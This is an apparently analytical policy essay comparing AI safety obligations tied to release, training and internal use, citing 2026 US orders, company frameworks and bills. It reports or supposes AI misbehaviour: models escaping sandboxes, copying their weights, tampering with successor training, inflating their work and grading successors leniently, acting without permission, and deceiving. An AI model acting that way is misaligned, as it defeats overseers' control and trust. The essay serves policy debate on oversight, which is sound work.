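American policy in 2026 mostly followed the access argument. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

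The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme around release. A developer could ask the government whether a model still under development was covered. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with the government. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry had wanted 14.

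The order also treats dangerous models as useful for defence. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Agencies could not offer access to such models if the government had forbidden developers to train them.

Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence to develop or release AI models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads the clause as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. But the paper adds that the classified test is just what a mandatory system would need.

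Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department took much stronger action under a different authority, using export controls against Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the government told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The government had discovered that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Anthropic had released the model only days before.

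OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, also came out under restrictions. On 26 June the company offered it to a small group of partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release in July. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework, which it declined to publish. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, recounts these events and concludes that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, had reached a similar conclusion in June.

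Other critics questioned the legal basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether the government could have used its list of controlled exports, which sorts items into specific categories. A Biden administration rule was to add a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* objects that the president's approach to regulation gives the executive broad discretion.

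The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model. It asks Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and review by the courts.

These events partly support the access argument. Customers used Fable 5 as a service, so Anthropic could withdraw it within days of release, and the reported order concerned access rather than training. The events also show that estimates of how well release safeguards work can be unreliable. The hypothetical calculation assumed that safeguards stop 95% of misuse, but the government acted because it had found a way around the actual safeguards.

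Government control over release may also extend to what companies do internally. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the June action as the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models. The paper suggests that a government willing to do this could also forbid hazardous activities inside a company, such as fully automating AI development.

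### Anthropic's comparison with aviation

On 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department acted, Amodei called for a legal power to block dangerous models. He compared AI models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wanted regulation to follow the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees civil aviation in the United States. Frontier models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government could have their release "blocked or reversed" if they failed.

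Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* sets out the details. The rules would cover a developer whose models need more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and which either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Such a developer would test its models for four dangers:

- help with biological weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- automated research that could make the other three worse

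It would also have to publish the results, let an independent evaluator review them, and maintain a security programme covering the weights, the training systems and threats from its own staff.

The amount of computation determines which developers must follow the rules, but it doesn't restrict who may train. A government agency could act if a developer skipped the required reports or evaluations, if the evaluator lacked independence or access, or if an assessment found that the models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use, but none of these remedies would stop a training run.

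Anthropic also worries that this power could be abused. It suggests that the agency should act only on the listed violations, not on its own judgement of risk, and that it might have to ask a court to impose any remedy. These limits would be harder to apply to training. A court can review an independent evaluator's finding that a finished model is dangerous, but early in a training run there may be no such finding.

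The proposal does cover some activity inside the company. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from developing and storing a model, and the twice-yearly risk reports must cover any model in internal use that is substantially riskier than the ones on sale. Since Anthropic also uses "deployment" to describe internal use, a ban on deployment might also stop a company's own staff from using a model, though the text is unclear on this. This matters for automated research, which can speed up AI development even if no model is released.

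OpenAI's blueprint is weaker on release. It would require a government agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate models before release. But as Khan points out, the agency could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The rule's effect would therefore depend on how many models the agency had the staff to evaluate in time.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted the opposite complaint, that Anthropic was proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds weaken that charge by exempting small companies, but a company growing towards the frontier would eventually have to meet the same requirements.

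The comparison with aviation works only if a model in training resembles an aircraft in a hangar, which endangers few people until it flies. Amodei limited the comparison to "the current stage" of AI progress. The most powerful systems might later resemble material for nuclear weapons, and might then need more aggressive rules than the ones Anthropic proposed in June. He thought this might happen relatively soon, but did not want to write rules for it yet. Governments restrict who may produce, hold and sell nuclear material, so similar rules for AI would probably cover training too.

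### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally banned dangerous releases, but the ban was dropped before the bill became law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to write and publish a safety protocol, record their tests and put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a frontier model. It also prohibited them from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways.

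That version counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, but exempted training, developing and evaluating one. A developer could therefore have trained and kept a model that it was forbidden to deploy.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original provisions with new ones that take effect on 1 January 2027. The new provisions drop the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, narrow the definition of deployment to making a model available to third parties, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

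Like California's Senate Bill 53, the new text requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that covers deployment, extensive internal use and the security of unreleased weights. Both also require the developer to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal risk. Under the new text, the developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, before or when it deploys the model.

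One clause does apply to development. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The clause sets no safety test, although it resembles a licence to train. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

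The law could still create a training obligation indirectly. The state can fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, so a company that had promised in its framework to halt a training run would risk a fine if it continued. The law lets each company decide whether to make that promise.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a bill from July 2026, has a similar structure. It would require large developers to explain how they protect weights that are not public and how they decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally, but not how they decide whether to train one.

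### What the argument assumes

The access argument concerns people outside the company. An employee may already be able to misuse a model without any release or theft, so security has to cover insiders as well. A model could also cause harm by itself, without anyone gaining access. The argument simply assumes that this danger is very small before release, with no separate reason to think so.

The case for tying obligations to release depends on developers knowing what a model can do by the time they decide whether to release it. If tests miss a dangerous ability, any duty triggered by that ability never takes effect. Iterative deployment partly addresses this problem, but only when the early failures are small enough to survive and the developer can withdraw the model. Since nobody can recall published weights, this argument implies that the rules should be much stricter for publishing them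 than for offering a model as a service.

The case against training obligations weakens if no protection a company could afford would stop a determined government from stealing the weights. The company could then keep the model from that government only by not training it, so the access argument would itself lead to a training obligation. G42's framework already reflects this reasoning by calling for a pause in development when security is inadequate.

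Finally, obligations tied to release depend on someone being willing to withhold a finished model. In the invented example, a developer could remove the risk of misuse after release by keeping the model in-house, but by then it has paid for the training and may have competitors about to release something similar. If companies give in to that pressure, an obligation that begins only at release may come too late to have much effect. Anthropic's answer in June was to give an outside authority the power to refuse a release. The RAISE Act lost its version of that power before taking effect, and OpenAI's blueprint never included one. When the government forced a frontier model off the market in June, it had to rely on export controls.

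## The case for tying obligations to training

Supporters of training obligations think a duty that begins at release comes too late, because the model already exists and may do harm before then. Thieves can steal its weights, employees can leak them, and the company that owns them can misuse them. A company that has paid for a model will also be reluctant to leave it unused. And a regulator can find a handful of large training runs more easily than it can supervise millions of uses.

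### Harm during training

Amodei's comparison with aviation treats a model in training like an aircraft that has not yet left the ground. More than a year earlier, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had contrasted AI with aircraft in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, writing that an aircraft's safety risks begin when it starts flying, but people could lose control of an AI system while it is still in training.

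Proponents of tying obligations to training worry that a model could cause harm before it is deployed. Developers reward a model for results and cannot directly choose its aims, so it may pursue aims they did not intend. During reinforcement learning, the model already writes programs and uses tools. A model capable enough to find a flaw in its sandbox could copy its weights elsewhere, tamper with the training of later models, or attack outside systems. Safeguards against misuse by customers would not prevent this, because customers do not yet have access to the model.

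A capable model is dangerous when someone runs it with access to other systems. Its stored weights do nothing on their own. Training a model involves running it, so the danger can arise during training. A developer can reduce that danger by changing the conditions of training or by not training the model at all, but it has to choose those conditions before it knows how the model will behave.

### The sum with one number changed

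In the made-up calculation for the access argument, the model had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself before release. If that chance is 2% and every other number stays the same, this route contributes 20 of the 35 units of expected harm. The table compares the developer's possible responses.

| What the developer does | Misuse after release | Theft | The model itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
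| Trains the model and releases it with safeguards | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Trains the model and never releases it | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Never releases it, and halves the chance of theft | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Trains in stricter isolation, which cuts the 2% to 0.5%, then releases with safeguards | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Does not train the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the strictest possible release obligation, never releasing the model, removes only 5 of the 35 units. Stricter isolation during training removes 15, even though the developer still releases the model.

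Whether to train a model also depends on how much good it would do. If releasing it would bring benefits worth 25 units, training is worthwhile when the chance of harm before release is 0.1%, but not when it is 2%. The break-even point is 1%, since 5 + 10 + (1% × 1,000) = 25. Two people who agree about misuse, theft and the benefits of AI can therefore disagree about whether to train because one puts this chance slightly below 1% and the other slightly above. Stricter isolation lowers the expected harm to 20 units and makes training worthwhile again, so a high estimate of the danger can justify conditions on training without justifying a ban.

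These numbers don't show that the obligation must apply to training. "Before release" includes the months when a developer's own staff use the model. If most of the 20 units came from that period, a rule on internal use could remove them without placing obligations on training.

### Keeping dangerous weights

The same calculation counts a 2% chance of theft only once. But a company may keep a model for years, and thieves can keep trying. If the chance is 2% a year, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%, and the expected harm from theft rises from 10 units to about 48. This probably overstates the danger, because an old model becomes less useful to attackers as defenders repair the flaws it can find. The company could also delete the weights, as version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have required in some cases. Otherwise, it must keep protecting them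 even if it decides not to release the model.

The company's own use of the model is a separate problem, which the access argument misses because it assumes that the developer is a safe keeper and everyone else is a possible attacker. A company with a model that can break into well-defended networks could use it against competitors or a government, and so could whoever later bought or took over the company. A strict release rule might even make this problem worse, since the company would be the only one with the ability.

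Other fields often regulate possession for similar reasons. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before it may hold anthrax bacteria, and a company needs a licence to hold enriched uranium. Both requirements apply even if the holder never sells or ships the material.

The comparison supports licensing more than prohibition, because a registered laboratory may keep anthrax if it meets the conditions. But the comparison is imperfect, because regulators knew what anthrax does before they decided who could hold it, whereas a model's abilities become clear only as it is trained. An AI regulator would therefore have to license training when it could only estimate how dangerous the model would be.

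### Pressure to use a finished model

A company has more to lose by obeying a safety rule after training than before. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and would earn $1.2 billion if released. If a rule stops the company from starting the training run, the company gives up an expected profit of $200 million. If the rule stops it from releasing the finished model, it gives up $1.2 billion of revenue, because it cannot recover the $1 billion it has already spent. Obeying the rule is now six times as expensive, so the company has a much stronger motive to interpret the test results generously or lobby for an exception.

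Campos and colleagues recommend that developers do most of their risk management before the final training run, partly to keep it away from the commercial pressure to cut safety work in time for a release. Their other reason is that some protections, such as strong containment, take so long to build that a developer who starts late will not have them when it needs them.

Events in 2026 give this argument some support. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public in April, although its framework did not require it to, which shows that a company can resist the pressure to release a model. But by June it was selling what HSF Kramer called essentially the same model with certain limits. Anthropic may have had good safety reasons for the change, but outsiders cannot easily distinguish such a decision from one made because a company needed the revenue.

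### Counting training runs

Training also looks like a convenient stage for a regulator to intervene. Suppose a data-centre chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for Anthropic's proposed rules, would take about 800 years on one chip. To finish in a month, a developer would need about 10,000 chips working together, in a building that draws as much electricity as a small town. Few companies can do this, and they cannot easily hide it. After training, however, millions of people may use the model, and anyone who obtains the weights can run it on far fewer chips.

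The advantage is limited. An inspector who sees a data centre from the road may not know whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer can also split a training run across several sites. And better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so a developer may later be able to train an equally dangerous model with a run too small to attract attention.

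### What a training obligation could require

The case for training obligations leads to several different proposals, and an objection to one may not apply to the others:

- *Assessment before training.* The developer must study the risks and prepare safeguards before it starts the final run.
- *A conditional pause.* The developer may train until the model reaches a danger threshold, and must then stop if its safeguards are not ready.
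- *A compute cap.* No one may use more than a set amount of computation in a training run, under a national law or a treaty.
- *A ban.* No one may develop certain kinds of AI system at all.

### Assessment before the final run

Campos and colleagues set out the most detailed version of the mildest proposal. The developer first chooses a risk tolerance, the amount of risk it promises not to exceed. It then pairs measurements of the model's ability with measurements of its own safeguards. In a hypothetical example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must reach a set level of security to keep the chance of causing $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If it cannot reach that level, it must pause development.

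The developer can do most of this work before the model is finished. It can describe how harm could happen, choose its tolerance and set the thresholds. It can also use scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model will improve with more computation and data, to estimate which thresholds the new model will cross, and have the safeguards ready by then. Only the tests of the model itself and the search for unexpected dangers have to wait for training.

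This partly answers Amodei's complaint that rules written far in advance miss the dangers that matter. The developer updates its thresholds when tests during training find something new, so the early plan does not have to be right about everything. But the plan depends on reasonable forecasts, and Campos and colleagues accept that scaling laws cannot replace testing. A developer that underestimates its model will find out partway through the run that it needs protections it has not built.

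The proposal could also be much stricter than it looks. Once a model is so capable that tests can no longer show it is too weak to do harm, the developer would need positive evidence that it is safe. Campos and colleagues wrote that, as of early 2025, no method could provide strong evidence of this kind for large language models. Taken literally, their rule would then stop development until someone invented one. They instead ask developers to have credible plans for creating such methods, which gives a company much more room to continue.

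### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California nearly made assessment before training a legal duty. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and build the means to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people were running from published weights.

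The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected to regulating models based on their cost and the computation they needed. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill didn't consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

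These objections imply different remedies. If small models can be just as dangerous, the remedy might be a law that covers more models. If the danger depends on where people use a system, the remedy is a law about use, and the size of the training run hardly matters. The second objection makes sense for a model that misjudges loan applications. It is weaker for a model that escapes from its developer or helps someone make a weapon, since neither event requires anyone to deploy the model in a high-risk setting.

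The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the state had to choose between requiring safe development and allowing unsafe development with limits on use. Thezvi thought the limits would fail because nobody could enforce them on users, let alone on the systems themselves. Enforcement is largely impossible, as thezvi says, when a model's weights are published, but less so when the model is offered as a service.

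Newsom was right that computation is a crude measure of danger. A compute threshold misses some small dangerous models and catches some large harmless ones. How much it matters that a harmless model is caught depends on what the rule requires. SB 1047 would have made the model's developer write an unnecessary protocol and build an unnecessary off switch, but it would still have allowed the training, which a compute cap would have prohibited. Newsom's objection is therefore much stronger against a cap than against the bill he vetoed. California's next law on the subject, Senate Bill 53, nevertheless relied on published frameworks and left out the duties that SB 1047 would have imposed before training.

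### The 2023 dispute over pausing

The argument over conditional pauses began in March 2023, when Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and others signed an open letter calling for an unconditional pause. They wanted all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) later quoted the passage about a moratorium in a draft bill.

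The leading developers did not stop, but six months later Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which offered a different kind of pause. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, describes the core idea of such policies as "evaluation-gated scaling", meaning that a developer may continue to build larger models only while tests show its safeguards are adequate. He takes the idea from a 2023 essay by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that called responsible scaling policies "pauses done right" in its title.

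The advantage of a conditional pause over the one in the open letter is that it lasts until safeguards are ready. The letter's six-month pause would have ended whether or not anyone had made the models safer, and training could then have resumed with the same dangers. The disadvantage of a conditional pause is that it depends on the condition working. Pistillo collects complaints that companies defined their thresholds loosely, that outsiders could not check whether a model had crossed one, and that Anthropic had not yet defined its highest thresholds. People who wanted an immediate pause could reply that a company may never pause if it both writes the condition and judges whether the condition has been met.

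Anthropic summarised its policy as a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. A critic argued in an online discussion that "and/or" would allow Anthropic to delay a release while continuing to train larger models internally, which was hardly a robust commitment to pause. A defender replied that the policy contained separate commitments on scaling and deployment, each with its own triggers, and that anyone who read the whole document would see this.

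The defender was right that the 2023 policy promised to pause training. But later versions moved closer to the critic's reading, and under version 2.2 only a security failure could lead to a pause.

The sentence reappeared three years later in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders dated 3 September 2026. The announcement listed it with promises by OpenAI and Meta to halt development, and stated that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. That was too harsh on OpenAI, which had just paused some of its frontier training. But it was fair to point out that the wording of the promises let the companies decide when to stop.

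### Compute caps and treaties

A compute cap avoids this problem because it does not depend on anyone's judgement of a model. An inspector with access to the data centre could in principle check whether a training run exceeded the limit. But the limit has to fall over time, since better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halves each year, then after three years a cap of 10²⁵ operations will permit models that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ when the cap began.

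American lawmakers have also tried to limit the supply of computation. A bill Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) on 25 March would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. This is even less precise than a cap on training runs, because developers could keep training in the data centres they already have, while hospitals and other customers that only want to use existing models might run short of capacity.

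A national cap binds only the developers in that country, so many of its supporters also want a treaty. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said early in 2026 that they would favour a pause or slowdown if others joined in, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). In September, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, called for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between the United States and China (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Large training runs suit such an agreement because inspectors can count chips, whereas they would have little hope of checking how each country's companies use their models. Inspectors would still need access to the data centres to learn what the chips were doing.

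### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled the strictest American proposal on 23 September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines all four kinds of obligation. It would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in most areas or could overpower them. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it to the public.

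Anthropic's June proposal uses the same figure only to help determine which developers must follow the testing rules, but the bill would use it to determine which models nobody may develop during the pause. That pause would end when the government was ready, while the conditional pauses in company frameworks end when a particular developer has finished its safeguards.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on the outcome. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain has a similar bill.

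The definition of superintelligence changed while the sponsors were preparing the bill. In early September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* described it as a system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or be easily modified to do so. Much existing AI might have met that description. When they unveiled the bill, the definition quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* required the system to exceed human performance across most domains or be able to destroy or disempower humanity.

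The narrower definition matters less than it seems to, because the bill also prohibits systems well short of superintelligence. It lists six "precursor characteristics" and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed any of them. The list includes deceiving humans, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and being able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors themselves had described current models as able to automate research and hack into computers. By their own account, then, the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. Reckless violations, as well as deliberate ones, could bring up to 20 years in prison.

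Pistillo also wants rules to account for the abilities that come before the most dangerous ones. Standards bodies would list these "precursory capabilities" so that developers get an earlier and more precise warning and can add safeguards in time. Under the bill, a similar warning sign is instead enough to make the system illegal, which would give any developer good reason to avoid looking for it.

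A ban on possession would also obstruct safety research. Researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people so they can study how deception arises and test ways of detecting it. As Reason describes the bill, building or even keeping such a model would be a crime. The same clause would probably have forced Anthropic to give up Mythos, even for defensive work. A supporter of the ban could answer that researchers can learn much from weaker models, and that studying the most dangerous systems is not worth the risk of creating them. But some failures appear only in capable models. OpenAI's tests did not capture the unwanted behaviour of its long-running model until employees began to use it.

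Lawmakers could partly answer this objection by licensing a few closely guarded laboratories to hold banned systems, as governments do with dangerous pathogens. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems, so somebody would presumably have to keep those systems for a while. Letting researchers create a banned system for study would go further and expose the laboratory to the same risks of theft and loss of control that the ban is meant to prevent.

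The bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, which improves the bill's chances of a vote, but President Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence and could veto it. Casar has since suggested a shorter bill that would forbid only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones, and thinks it might attract some Republicans. Reason objects that the original bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. A shorter bill would need a definition that distinguishes an AI system improving its successor from an engineer using AI to write code, which engineers at leading developers already do a great deal.

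## The case for obligations at every stage, including internal use

Casar's shorter bill would regulate the use of one model to help build the next inside a company. Rules on release don't cover this work, and rules on training may leave out much of it too. Supporters of a third view would therefore let developers keep training powerful models, but would require separate evidence of safety before a developer starts or continues a training run, before its own staff use the model, and before it releases the model.

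The evidence differs because the developer knows more at each stage. Before a training run, it can show that the weights are unlikely to be stolen, that the training environment is properly isolated and that its tests are ready, but not how the finished model will behave. Before internal deployment, it can test the model itself, and before release, it can test the safeguards against misuse by customers. This partly answers Amodei's worry about rules written too early, since developers don't have to prove anything about a model before it exists.

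A model still needs an earlier review even if it passes a later one. It may be more dangerous inside the company, where staff let it change code and run experiments, than in a customer product that only answers questions.

### Harm that no customer sees

The main reason to regulate internal deployment is that AI models now help build their successors. Suppose a model has learned to make its work look better than it is. Staff ask it to write practice tasks for the next model and grade the answers. It gives high marks to answers that also look better than they are, so training rewards the next model for the same fault. That model is more capable, and staff use it to help train a third. If the company releases only the third model, the release review comes two generations after the fault appeared, and customers had no chance to notice it in the first model.

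AI already does enough AI research to affect the pace of progress. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn of 2026, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI doing AI research.

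The estimate is rough. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software engineer, points out that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The finding shows that internal use affects how fast models improve, but not how easily a fault would pass from one model to the next.

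Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also suggests that internal use deserves attention. For the kinds of misalignment that Anthropic knows about, or that appear only in certain situations, the company judges that a misaligned model is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through its own. A developer that assessed these dangers only before release would be checking the safer of the two uses. Catastrophes from deliberate misuse are probably more likely to come from customers, because a popular model has many millions of users and a company has a few thousand employees.

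Internal use also has one safety advantage, which is that the company knows who its users are and can withdraw a model from all of them at once. Supporters of obligations at every stage can accept this and ask for less evidence before staff use a model to summarise documents than before it works on training its successor. Google DeepMind's framework already makes a similar distinction by requiring safeguards only for "high-risk" internal deployment.

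### The incentive to withhold release

A rule that applies only at release gives developers a reason to use a model internally instead of releasing it. Suppose the safety work needed for a release takes three months. The developer can spend those months using the model to build a better one, and if it succeeds, it may never finish the safety work on the first. Stronger models are more useful for research and harder to make safe for the public, so this incentive grows with a model's ability, and the rule would be most likely to miss the most dangerous models.

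Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for fifteen weeks before the general public got a model of its class, Fable 5. Anthropic had good reasons to keep such a model from the public until then, and a strict release rule might have required it to. But that rule would not have restricted what the model did inside the company.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many staff no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold models back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

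Anthropic's answer is right about misalignment, since withholding a model from sale doesn't limit what it can do inside the company. The answer also implies that a model too dangerous to sell should have to pass a review before staff can use it.

The incentive argument is still mostly a prediction. The staff in Axios' report were worried about safety, and nobody has shown that a developer withheld a model to avoid a release rule. Withholding a model is also expensive, because the developer gives up income that could help pay for its training runs. But it can sell a weaker model and keep the stronger one for research, and it gains more from doing this as that research comes to depend more on AI.

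### OpenAI's sign-offs for training runs

After its models broke out of test environments in July, OpenAI moved in two documents towards obligations at every stage. The first, a set of guidelines published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. The company wants this documentation to become a full safety case.

The guidelines also cover who must approve the documentation. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure in detail. The team responsible for the run explains in writing why it believes the run is safe, covering how it will train the model to behave, isolate it and monitor it. Someone outside that team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply.

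Under the guidelines, the case next goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. The head of safety can therefore stop the run even if outvoted, whereas version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI's leadership reject safety advice.

Other duties continue after approval. The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors must have enough access to check it. If a problem emerges that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run immediately. After a serious incident, it must publish its findings and tell any outsiders who were harmed.

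The blogger thezvi would go further, arguing in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* for vetoes at many levels, including the board and the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not concentrated in one layer of management. Thezvi also wants attempted harmful behaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. A company that counts only successful attempts would learn less about whether its models are becoming more dangerous.

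OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. They cover only reinforcement learning and leave out pretraining, which produces the first weights worth stealing.

The three-stage scheme OpenAI described on 18 November is broader, because it requires a review of the model and its safeguards before staff use the model and again before release. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of a board committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions the group has to see.

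In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But the company hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning (RL) and use it for later versions of GPT-6. The cancellation would have satisfied a rule that covered only releases, whereas the September guidelines require separate documentation for each new frontier RL run on that base model. That documentation should explain why more training is likely to remove the faults rather than hide them.

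### Amodei's five principles

Amodei came to a similar position by a different route. In June Amodei had asked only for a power to block deployment. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would also cover training and internal use. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and other reporters describe its five principles:

- *Risk assessment.* A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security before it starts training a new frontier model and before it deploys one internally.
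- *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Regulators could block a release, and also internal training or deployment, if they found the risk unacceptable.
- *Embedded evaluators.* Independent evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as its employees.
- *A speed limit on self-improvement.* A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
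- *Pacing the frontier.* Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. But his fifth principle could stop a particular training run while its developer's safeguards fell short. It resembles the conditional pause that Anthropic promised in 2023, except that a regulator rather than the company would decide when the condition applies.

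### How much a waiting period would slow research

The waiting period is the newest of the five ideas. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to test a new model and improve security before the model begins work on its successor, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). A qualified agency could extend the wait.

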